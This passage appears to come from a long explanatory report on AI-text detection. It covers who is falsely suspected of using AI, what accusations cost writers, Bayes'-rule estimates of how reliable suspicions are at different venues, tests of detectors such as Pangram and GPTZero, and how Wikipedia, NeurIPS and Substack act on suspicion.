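AI wrote none of the press releases, so all of these percentages are false-positive rates. They are probably higher than they would be in ordinary reading, because the researchers had told participants that the freelancers might have used AI.

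The differences between groups are less certain. The same two White men's names appeared in all three experiments, and suspicion of them ranged from 35.1% to 42.2%, a spread as large as any gap between two groups. Men drew more suspicion than women only when the text had the wordier style. In the other two experiments, that style raised suspicion of both groups being compared, so how people write may matter more than the name above the text.

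Writers of formal Nigerian or Kenyan English may be at particular risk of false accusation, since words such as "delve" are more common in African English. Nobody seems to have measured how often readers wrongly suspect them. As an invented example, suppose a word appears in 50% of AI texts, 5% of American texts and 25% of Nigerian texts. If a reader sees equal numbers of AI and American texts, a suspicion based on that word is wrong one time in 11. If the human texts are Nigerian instead, it is wrong one time in three. A reader who learned the sign from American writing will be equally confident in both cases.

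Autistic writers describe a similar problem. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) mentions a professor who was falsely accused of using AI to write emails. A student accused by her professor thought her "formulaic" style was to blame. Individual accounts like these can't show whether readers suspect autistic writers more often than others. The same is true of writers in formulaic genres, such as the exam-guide writers whom Dibia's reviewers accused.

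### Whom do detectors flag?

The best-known evidence on second-language writers comes from a test of older AI detectors. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, in 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for the TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the essays AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

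Liang and colleagues attributed the false positives to low perplexity, meaning that a language model can easily predict the words in a text. People writing in a second language tend to choose common words, which makes their writing more predictable, and the detectors classified predictable text as AI-generated.

Newer results depend heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* compares 13 of them on papers that non-native English speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot. These are five of the 13, before and after a professional human editor worked on the papers:

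| Detector | Unedited papers flagged as AI | Edited papers flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These detectors are publicly available research tools, not the commercial products that publishers use. The comparison also included no papers by native speakers, so it shows how much the choice of detector matters, but not how biased each detector is.

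A 2026 test of 16 detectors by Stowe and colleagues, cited in Kirichenko's *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), found that detectors still label English learners' essays machine-written more often than other essays. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) counters that Liang's dataset was small and that carefully developed detectors aren't necessarily biased against these writers. The 61% figure is out of date, but a second-language writer's risk of being wrongly accused still depends on which detector the accuser chooses.

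The measured difference in how often a detector flags autistic writers and other writers is small. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, well before today's chatbots. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of similar posts from general forums.

People may be more likely to be wrongly accused when their writing is formulaic. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that detectors wrongly flag formulaic parts of academic papers, such as literature reviews, more often than other parts. Kirichenko argues that rigid briefs and templates make human writing more like the text that detectors classify as machine-made.

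Kirichenko's own experiment doesn't test this directly, because its main comparison used only AI-written Russian texts. Changing the brief shifted the scores on four measures, three in one direction and one in the other. In a separate check, removing only the emphasis marks from a text changed the verdict from a confident "machine" to "human".

### Do Black writers face more suspicion?

In October 2026, Courquet-Lesaulnier, a journalist who has run newsrooms, argued that accusations of AI use have become prominent in how people talk about successful Black writers. The essay discusses four cases from that year. Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*, and Falade lost his deal. The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged 60% of H.M. Wolfe's *Daggermouth* and nearly all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize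 for African Writing. All four writers deny using AI to write the work.

Courquet-Lesaulnier objects to a double standard in which publishers use AI for marketing copy and rejection letters but treat a writer's suspected use as a scandal. This is not a claim that racism lies behind every accusation. Falade adds that popular white writers have talked openly about using AI and are "still doing fine". In *Should We Care If African Writers Are Using AI?*, Aromolaran (2026) argues that the dispute also shows that Africa's literary scene has yet to rethink its old assumptions about authenticity.

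Evidence is mixed on whether race affects who is wrongly accused. In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork, and Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. But readers of the fictional press releases suspected Black and white men about equally. In *BAID* (2025), a test of bias in detectors, the detectors also gave similar scores to essays by African American and white students.

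Vauhini Vara, writing in The Atlantic, also ran 25 earlier Caine Prize winners through Pangram, which classified all of them as human. This is some evidence that Pangram doesn't routinely mistake African literary prose for AI, but the sample is too small to rule out occasional errors. A detector that wrongly flagged one in ten such stories would still have about a 7% chance of classifying all 25 as human.

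None of this tests Courquet-Lesaulnier's main point, which is about whose success makes people suspicious enough to check. An unbiased detector would still produce unfair results if people used it mainly on Black prizewinners. Someone could test this by screening every prize-winning or heavily auctioned book from one year and comparing the flagged authors with those who faced public accusations. The four cases can't answer the question because Courquet-Lesaulnier chose them to illustrate the argument.

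### What an accusation costs

Writers can lose work when readers suspect them of using AI, even if nobody proves it. In the freelancer experiments, readers put their likelihood of hiring someone at about 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the text, and at about 40 when they were sure it was AI. None of the freelancers had done anything wrong in the experiments' terms. Part of the gap may exist because people suspect AI when they already dislike the writing.

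Ballard says an editor used AI on the self-published version of *Shy Girl*. She told The New York Times that her mental health was "at an all time low" and that the controversy had ruined her name. Not every accused writer suffers commercially. Wolfe's publisher stood by *Daggermouth*, which then entered The New York Times bestseller list at number one.

People who did only part of the work can also face hostility. The publisher Tor withdrew a book cover in November 2026 after readers suspected generative AI, and the novelists asked their fans not to "flame the artist". Avis, who describes the case, notes that people can make an accusation with one click and that the accused may have no defence. Avis also mentions a report that public shaming in universities keeps people quiet about how they work.

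Other writers change their style before anyone accuses them. McGraw learned to use em dashes at journalism school and used them for decades, but now avoids them, along with certain words and sentence constructions. She also leaves out some commas in the hope that the inconsistency will look human. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) describes the same reaction among writers more generally. In *Show Your Receipts*, Avis (2026) reports spending two years unlearning the "not just X, it's Y" pattern, which Avis had used happily in 2019.

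Some readers do accuse writers of using AI because of em dashes. Besides the complaints about Nike's post, an Amazon reviewer suspected AI use in *The Coming Wave*, a book about AI, partly because of its dashes and three-part sentences. Callison-Burch says detectors weigh patterns across a whole text, so one dash doesn't decide the result. A researcher Drucker interviewed has a colleague who refuses to give up the dash just because AI exists.

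The colleague may be right on practical grounds too. In the profile experiments, people took grammar mistakes as a sign of AI, so a missing comma could make an inexperienced reader more suspicious. The newest ChatGPT model uses far fewer em dashes than people do, so a writer who drops them punctuates more like the model. Leaving out commas also makes the text harder for honest readers to follow.

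### Does scrutiny deter hidden AI use?

People who make accusations are often defending readers. On 21 September 2026, Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* won a French literary prize, and an anonymous account on X announced that Pangram had found almost all of the tested passages to be AI-written. *The Author Who Never Used AI* (Kahl, 2026) identifies the man behind the account as Samuel Fitoussi, an essayist who worried that AI-written novels betray a long-standing understanding between authors and readers.

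Orélien's publishers at first defended him (Stargardter and Cheng, *Canadian and French publishers stand by author accused of using AI*, 2026). In October he denied using AI but admitted to past plagiarism (The News International, *Author of bestselling novel denies allegations he used AI for writing*, 2026). His Canadian publisher then examined the early versions and dropped him. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition over undisclosed AI use (Entangled Text, *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel*, 2026). The publishers might never have investigated without Fitoussi's post.

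Editors also have to manage their workload. Neil Clarke of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* told NPR that submissions doubled from about 1,100 a month in 2021, forcing him to close the submission portal in February 2023. Clarke thinks some detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the results, but he wants editors who suspect AI use to reject the submission without accusing the writer.

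Friedman (2026), in *Why the AI Detection Scandals Will End*, expects public scandals to fade, because the 2026 cases involved books that publishers acquired before they began screening. In *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, Friedman (2026) adds that the online panic bears little resemblance to what happens at agencies and publishing houses. Private screening would spare writers the public shaming, but they could still lose deals, as Mertens did after such a check.

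There is little evidence that scrutiny deters people from using AI. According to its title, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found both widespread use and a penalty, although applicants may not know about the penalty. Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises authors not to disclose AI use, according to Entangled Text. Similarly, but on a small scale, people stopped admitting AI use to the curl project soon after it began to ask.

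Hart's advice can make financial sense. Suppose that admitting AI use would cost a writer $3,000 in lost work, and that hiding it would cost $10,000 if someone found out. With a one-in-five chance of exposure, hiding it costs $2,000 on average, so the writer keeps quiet. Disclosure becomes cheaper if the chance of exposure rises above 30%, or if admitting AI use costs less than $2,000. Friedman suggests that a publisher who sees signs of AI involvement could say so and ask how the writer used it. That would make disclosure less costly only if the publisher accepted some answers.

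## When is it safe to dismiss something on a sign?

A reader who recognises 90% of AI-made pieces and wrongly suspects 10% of human-made ones will mostly be right on a feed full of AI content and mostly wrong on a site with little of it. Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century result in probability theory, gives the precision in each place, meaning the share of the reader's suspicions that are right. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate:

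precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If AI made 5% of 1,000 pieces, the reader suspects 45 of the 50 AI-made pieces and 95 of the 950 human-made ones. Only 45 of those 140 suspicions (32%) are right.

| Base rate | Correct suspicions per 1,000 pieces | Wrong suspicions per 1,000 pieces | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 99% |

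The reader is equally skilled in every row. At this skill level, a suspicion is more likely to be right than wrong only when AI made more than a tenth of the pieces.

### One false accusation in ten?

Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, gives volunteers misleading advice about how often they will falsely accuse an editor. According to the guide, heavy users of language models are right about 90% of the time, so an expert who tags 10 pages as AI-generated has "probably falsely accused one editor". But 90% is the share of all judgments that are right, and the number of false accusations depends on precision, the share of tagged pages that AI actually wrote. The two figures match only when AI wrote about half of the pages the expert looks at. If AI wrote 5% of them, about seven of the 10 tags would be wrong. At 20%, about three of the 10 would be wrong, and at 90%,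 about one tag in 80.

The 90% comes from the study by Russell and colleagues, in which frequent ChatGPT users had an average recall of 87% and a false-positive rate of about 6%. If 5% of texts were AI-generated, only 43% of those that such readers flagged as AI-generated would actually be so. If 20% were AI-generated, that share would rise to 78%.

To find AI text, the guide recommends that Wikipedia's editors search for several AI-sounding phrases from the same period at once, then check in the article's history that someone added the text in 2023 or later. AI text is probably far more common in the remaining pages than in the encyclopedia as a whole. However, an editor who found a page by searching for "stands as a testament" can't count the phrase as further evidence against it, since every page in the results contains it.

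### A pasted chatbot reply and a popular word

The same rule shows why a leftover artefact is stronger evidence of AI generation than a style marker. In an invented example, AI made 5,000 of the 100,000 pieces on a site. A pasted chatbot reply appears in 2% of the AI-made pieces and in one human-made piece in 100,000, perhaps because someone deleted the quotation marks around it. A fashionable word appears in 50% of the AI-made pieces and 10% of the human-made ones.

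| Sign | AI-made pieces with the sign | Human-made pieces with the sign | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted chatbot reply | 100 | about 1 | 99% |
| Fashionable word | 2,500 | 9,500 | 21% |

A reader who acts only on pasted replies wrongly dismisses about one writer but misses 4,900 AI-made pieces, so the absence of a pasted reply is very weak evidence that a person wrote the text. Acting on the word catches half of the AI-made pieces but wrongly dismisses 9,500 writers. If AI had made half of the site, the share of pieces containing the word that are AI-made would rise to 83%. A pasted reply would be almost certain proof at either base rate.

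### How much of each venue is AI-made?

Researchers have estimated the base rate for only a few venues. One of the clearest comparisons comes from NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference. The chairs of its position paper track, which takes papers that argue for a point of view, ran about 970 submissions through Pangram, along with papers from other tracks and years and from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

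CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) describes a University of Maryland study that ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers. The figure for social platforms in The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* comes from Pangram itself, which sells the detector.

The last column applies Bayes' rule to the reader with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate.

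| Venue | What counts as AI | Base rate | Reader's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT papers, 2025 | Pangram flagged at least half of the paper | 1.0% | 8% |
| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2025 | The same | 5.6% | 35% |
| American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Any AI text | just over 9% | about 47% |
| Self-published novels, 2023 to early 2026 | More than 25% AI text | 20.0% | 69% |
| Some social platforms, 2026 | AI-generated text | up to 40% | up to 86% |
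| NeurIPS dataset papers, 2026 | Pangram flagged at least half of the paper | 43.7% | 87% |
| Biomedical abstracts, 2025 | Any AI writing or editing | 53% | 91% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | Pangram flagged at least half of the paper | 70.5% | 96% |

The base rate can change quickly. In the NeurIPS datasets track, it rose from 5.6% to 43.7% in one year, so a reader judging by the same sign would have gone from usually wrong to usually right. Detector error is unlikely to explain the rise, since Pangram did not flag half or more of the text in any of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022, before ChatGPT.

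The rows aren't strictly comparable because each study set a different threshold for counting a text as AI-generated. The precision for biomedical abstracts is the most doubtful, since it depends on the assumption that a reader would notice 90% of the abstracts in which AI polished a sentence or two.

The average rate of AI text at a venue is also only a starting point, and readers should adjust it for anything they know about the writer. If 9% of newspaper articles contain AI text, the rate is presumably much lower for a columnist whose style hasn't changed since 2015, and higher for an unsigned product roundup.

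### Is a suspicious piece worth reading?

A sign's precision measures only how often pieces that show it are AI-generated. To decide whether to stop reading, the reader also needs to know how often those pieces are good.

In this invented example, a feed shows one reader 1,000 posts by strangers, half of them AI-made. Each post takes five minutes to read, and 30% of the human-made posts and 10% of the AI-made ones are worth reading.

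| Reader's judgment | Posts | Worthwhile AI-made posts | Worthwhile human-made posts | Share worth reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 500 | 45 | 15 | 12% |
| Human-made | 500 | 5 | 135 | 28% |

By skipping every suspicious post, the reader saves about 42 hours and misses 60 good posts. The reader was right that three quarters of those 60 were AI-made, and would still miss those 45 with better detection.

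Whether the saving is worth it depends on how much the reader values a good post. Let *p* be the chance that a post is good, *V* the time the reader would gladly spend to find a good one, and *c* the time it takes to read. Reading pays if

*pV* > *c*.

It takes about 42 minutes of reading to find a good post among the suspicious ones (5 / 0.12), and about 18 minutes among the others. For someone willing to spend half an hour to find a good post, only the others are worth reading. For someone willing to spend an hour, both groups are worth reading, and for someone willing to spend only ten minutes, neither is.

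Skimming changes the result more than any improvement in spotting AI does. If one minute is enough to tell whether a post is good, the reader can skim all 500 suspicious posts and finish only the 60 good ones. That takes about 12 minutes per good post, so even a reader willing to spend only half an hour on each should skim the posts instead of dismissing them. One minute isn't always enough, though, because a reader can need several paragraphs to see that a polished text is empty.

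The 12% figure probably makes suspicious posts look better than they are. People who use AI skilfully tend to escape notice, so the AI-made posts that readers recognise are likely to be worse than the average one. But the piece a reader wrongly dismisses can be far more valuable than a blog post. The curl maintainers kept reading reports in 2025, though most were worthless, because one missed flaw could do so much damage.

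This calculation also leaves out the harm to the writer. If a reader closes the tab, the writer loses one visit, but if the reader posts "this is AI", the writer may lose a book deal. If a false accusation does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, accusing someone makes sense only when precision is above 95%. The reader in these examples reaches that level only where AI made more than about 68% of the pieces. On the invented feed, where precision is 90%, suspicion is enough reason to skip a post but not to accuse its author.

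### Checks that beat style

A reliable early date for a text is the quickest way to clear its writer of using AI. Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide tells editors to check when a passage was added before calling it AI-generated, because searches for AI-sounding phrases turn up text from before 2023 "startlingly often". A date after November 2022 doesn't show whether AI wrote the text.

A date can show that a text is older than chatbots only if it comes from an edit history or an archived copy, not from the text itself. *Frontier models need only one text* asked AI models to judge authorship and give their reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was human because it contained a date earlier than chatbots. On texts with human ideas and AI wording, it judged the wording correctly 80.3% of the time overall but only 35.4% of the time when it used this argument, because AI had rewritten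 an old text and kept the date.

A reader can follow a citation to check whether the source exists and supports the claim. Nature (2026) describes a citation that the researcher Guillaume Cabanac came across. It resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but it named *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI didn't lead to his preprint.

An invented reference is weaker evidence of AI writing than it seems. Edward Tian, who heads the detector company GPTZero, estimated that only around half of the papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and found to contain invented citations were likely to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted (Fortune, 2026). The other authors may have used AI only for the bibliography, or made ordinary mistakes. The librarian Aaron Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that people produced references to non-existent papers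 long before chatbots, through typos and by copying citations to papers they hadn't read.

A false citation is a reason to distrust the claim it supports, whoever wrote it, but it doesn't settle whether the writer was a person or an AI. Correct citations are reassuring about the facts but aren't evidence that a person wrote the text.

An author with a history of work, an employer or a public talk can answer for a piece. This helps with the second inference, because a person with a reputation to lose has a reason to check what they publish. It can't show that they wrote the words. A missing biography doesn't prove AI use either, since many people have good reasons to write under a pseudonym.

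AI models can now make this check from the text alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users without searching the web. But Opus 5.5 couldn't identify the author of any of 91 stories by unknown writers. The method works best for people already known to be real, and it threatens people who rely on anonymity.

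A reader can check a claim against an independent source. If a post says that a bridge has closed, for example, the reader can look for the road authority's notice. Finding the notice shows that the claim is true, which is often all the reader wanted to know, but not whether AI wrote the post. A lack of independent confirmation means little for a personal memory or a new experiment, which may have only one source.

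The confirmation has to be independent, so ten posts that repeat one invented quotation count as a single source. Tay describes how a false reference looks more legitimate as other pages copy it, until someone who searches the web finds several pages citing the paper and concludes that it must exist.

One check is to ask the author about their choices. Someone who can explain why they left out certain figures, or what they tried first, has probably done the thinking. This is most useful for AI-edited work, where the wording doesn't show who had the ideas. The answers can't show who wrote the sentences, and a diligent person could learn to defend a chatbot's draft. Not getting a reply is also weak evidence, because authors have no obligation to answer strangers.

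NeurIPS made this check a formal procedure. Authors whose papers scored high, but not high enough for outright rejection, could appeal with a version history that marked the text before any AI edits, the text after the heaviest AI edits and the final paper. They had to show that the AI edits added no new substance and that a person had checked the result. Most newsletter writers keep no such record, so holding its absence against them would be unreasonable.

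### How accurate are AI detectors in 2026?

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy on AI text and GPTZero claims a false-positive rate of 0.08%. Outside tests largely support detector makers' claims about human text, but not always their claims about AI text.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words that well-known bloggers, novelists and scientists wrote before ChatGPT. It also had three chatbots write 297 passages from a short prompt and another 297 imitating one of these writers after seeing five samples.

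| Detector | Flagged as AI, of 495 human passages | Missed, of 297 plain AI passages | Missed, of 297 imitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, and they made up nearly one in ten of the fiction passages. The detectors missed imitations most often in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 25 of 99.

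A detector can make no errors on 495 passages and still have an error rate above zero. One that wrongly flags one human passage in 165 on average would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The passages also weren't fully independent, because each author supplied five. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false positives from Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts.

The largest independent test of the AI detector Pangram on scientific abstracts found one false positive in 5,000. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite *PNAS* abstracts published before ChatGPT's release. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then expanded them again. Pangram labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites fully human, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model Meta released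 later.

A flag from such a detector is therefore much more informative than a clean result. At a base rate of 5%, a flag on a Muse-Glimmer abstract would be right about 98% of the time, and still about 91% if the true false-positive rate were at the top of the study's margin of error. But a "fully human" result would lower the chance that Muse-Glimmer had rewritten an abstract only from 50% to 44%. For GPT-5 the same result would lower it from 50% to 6%, but the reader doesn't know which model a writer may have used.

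Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to find out why this happens. A detector trained on all of Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, and one trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught 26.6% of GPT-5's. These two models differed most from their predecessors in vocabulary, so detectors go out of date for much the same reason as readers' lists of signs.

Running several detectors and acting on any single flag makes false accusations more likely. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, 11.9% of the human-written abstracts were flagged by at least one. Clients or publishers who try one tool after another until one flags the text are doing the same on a smaller scale.

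*Frontier models need only one text* found that the newest general-purpose models detect AI writing about as well as specialised detectors. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, and Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector, each recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Carbon flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the result hardly favours the company, since GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well and cost $27 per 1,000 documents against Pangram's $376.

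### Mixed text

Detectors are less dependable when people and AI share the work. In a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers, reported by NPR, Pangram did best and correctly identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and AI sections. A test of 81 essays in Turnitin, which many universities use, suggested that detectors may overstate minor AI use and understate heavy use (Times Higher Education, *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, 2026).

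The label a detector gives matters as much as which detector is used. Pangram and GPTZero can label a document "AI", "mixed" or "human". On university admissions essays from before ChatGPT, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found very few false positives when only "AI" counted as AI use, and many more when "mixed" counted too. Anyone who treats a "mixed" result as proof will therefore misjudge human writing much more often than the low false-positive rates suggest.

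According to NeurIPS, Pangram divides a document into passages of roughly 250 to 350 words, flags each one it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI-generated text, and reports the share of passages flagged. A document can therefore score 100% even if AI didn't write every word. The score also depends on passage length. When the NeurIPS chairs tested ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, the average score was 100% with the usual passages, 91% with passages of about 100 words and 62% with passages of about 50. Cutting the real submissions into 100-word passages lowered the share that scored at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%.

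To test whether Pangram would flag ordinary AI editing, the chairs had GPT-5.5 proofread, polish or translate ten human-written passages in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the results that the conference's policy allowed, but ten passages are too few to rule out false alarms for one careful author in five. In contrast, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged 64% of lightly edited abstracts. The two tests used different texts and different kinds of editing, and nobody has reconciled their results.

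Knowing who had the ideas would help more with the second inference. *Frontier models need only one text* asked models to judge ideas and wording separately. When AI had written or polished the wording of a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a person 99.3% of the time. The reverse case, where a person wrote up AI's ideas in their own words, was harder. Fable 5.2 recognised it 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. Many of the texts with human ideas were existing human documents that AI had rewritten, so the test doesn't show how well a model would judge an article that began as hours of dictation.

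### What Wikipedia, NeurIPS and Substack do with a suspicion

Wikipedia's rule G15 lets administrators delete a page without the usual week of discussion, and it requires the strongest evidence. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* says the rule covers pages that "could only plausibly have been generated" by a language model and that nobody can have reviewed properly. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the two main triggers. One is a chatbot's reply left in the text, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other is a fabricated citation, such as one to a paper that doesn't exist or to beetle research in a computer science article.

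A chatbot's reply left in an article is evidence both that AI wrote the text and that nobody checked it. According to Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, the editors behind the policy reasoned that someone who leaves such a reply in an article hasn't even proofread it. Words such as "vibrant" aren't evidence of that, and Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* notes that the signs on its list that fall outside the policy aren't enough for speedy deletion.

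Wikipedia treats editors more harshly once others have established that they have a history of adding AI text. Its guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets people undo such an editor's similar edits from the same period without reviewing each one. In terms of Bayes' rule, the editor's record has raised the base rate for their other edits. Presumptive removal will delete some sound paragraphs, so any editor can restore one after checking its content and sources and taking responsibility for it.

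NeurIPS relied on a detector to reject position papers, but set high thresholds and looked for other evidence. Using the 100-word passages, it rejected 77 papers with scores of at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had authors with several solo papers or another rejected submission. The last 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied AI use or not declared any. NeurIPS allowed appeals for 123 more papers. The chairs admitted that authors who use AI responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the policy. They put the burden of proof on authors because they didn't want reviewers to have to tell the two groups apart.

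Substack lets readers decide for themselves. On 21 July 2026, it added a "scan for AI text" option to the menu of each new post, McPhee (2026) reports in *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature*. When a reader selects it, Pangram estimates what percentage of the text is AI-generated. According to The Next Web, the scan needs more than 100 words, also works on notes and comments, and shows the result only to the person who requested it.

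A Substack spokesperson told 404 Media for *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* that scans don't affect how readers discover posts, and that writers can turn scanning off or remove results they consider mistaken. Writers can also add a "How I make this" statement about their process. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, still warned that a single false accusation can damage a reputation almost irreversibly. Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the statements but objected that scoring posts starts from suspicion and closes off dialogue.

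Private results limit the damage from a false positive, although a reader can still post a screenshot. The limits of a correct result are harder to fix. Substack concedes that the scan can show only whether AI shaped the words, not whether the writer took care. *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* compares the scan to Meta's "Made with AI" label, which appeared on a real photograph because the photographer had used AI in editing. The label was accurate, but most people took it to mean that AI had generated the picture.

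Writers who distrust Substack's AI-detection scan can turn it off, but readers then see the message "AI detection unavailable", as *Is Substack's New AI-Detection Tool Good or Bad for Writers?* explains. Those readers can't tell whether the writer is hiding a chatbot's work or doesn't want a false result next to their name.
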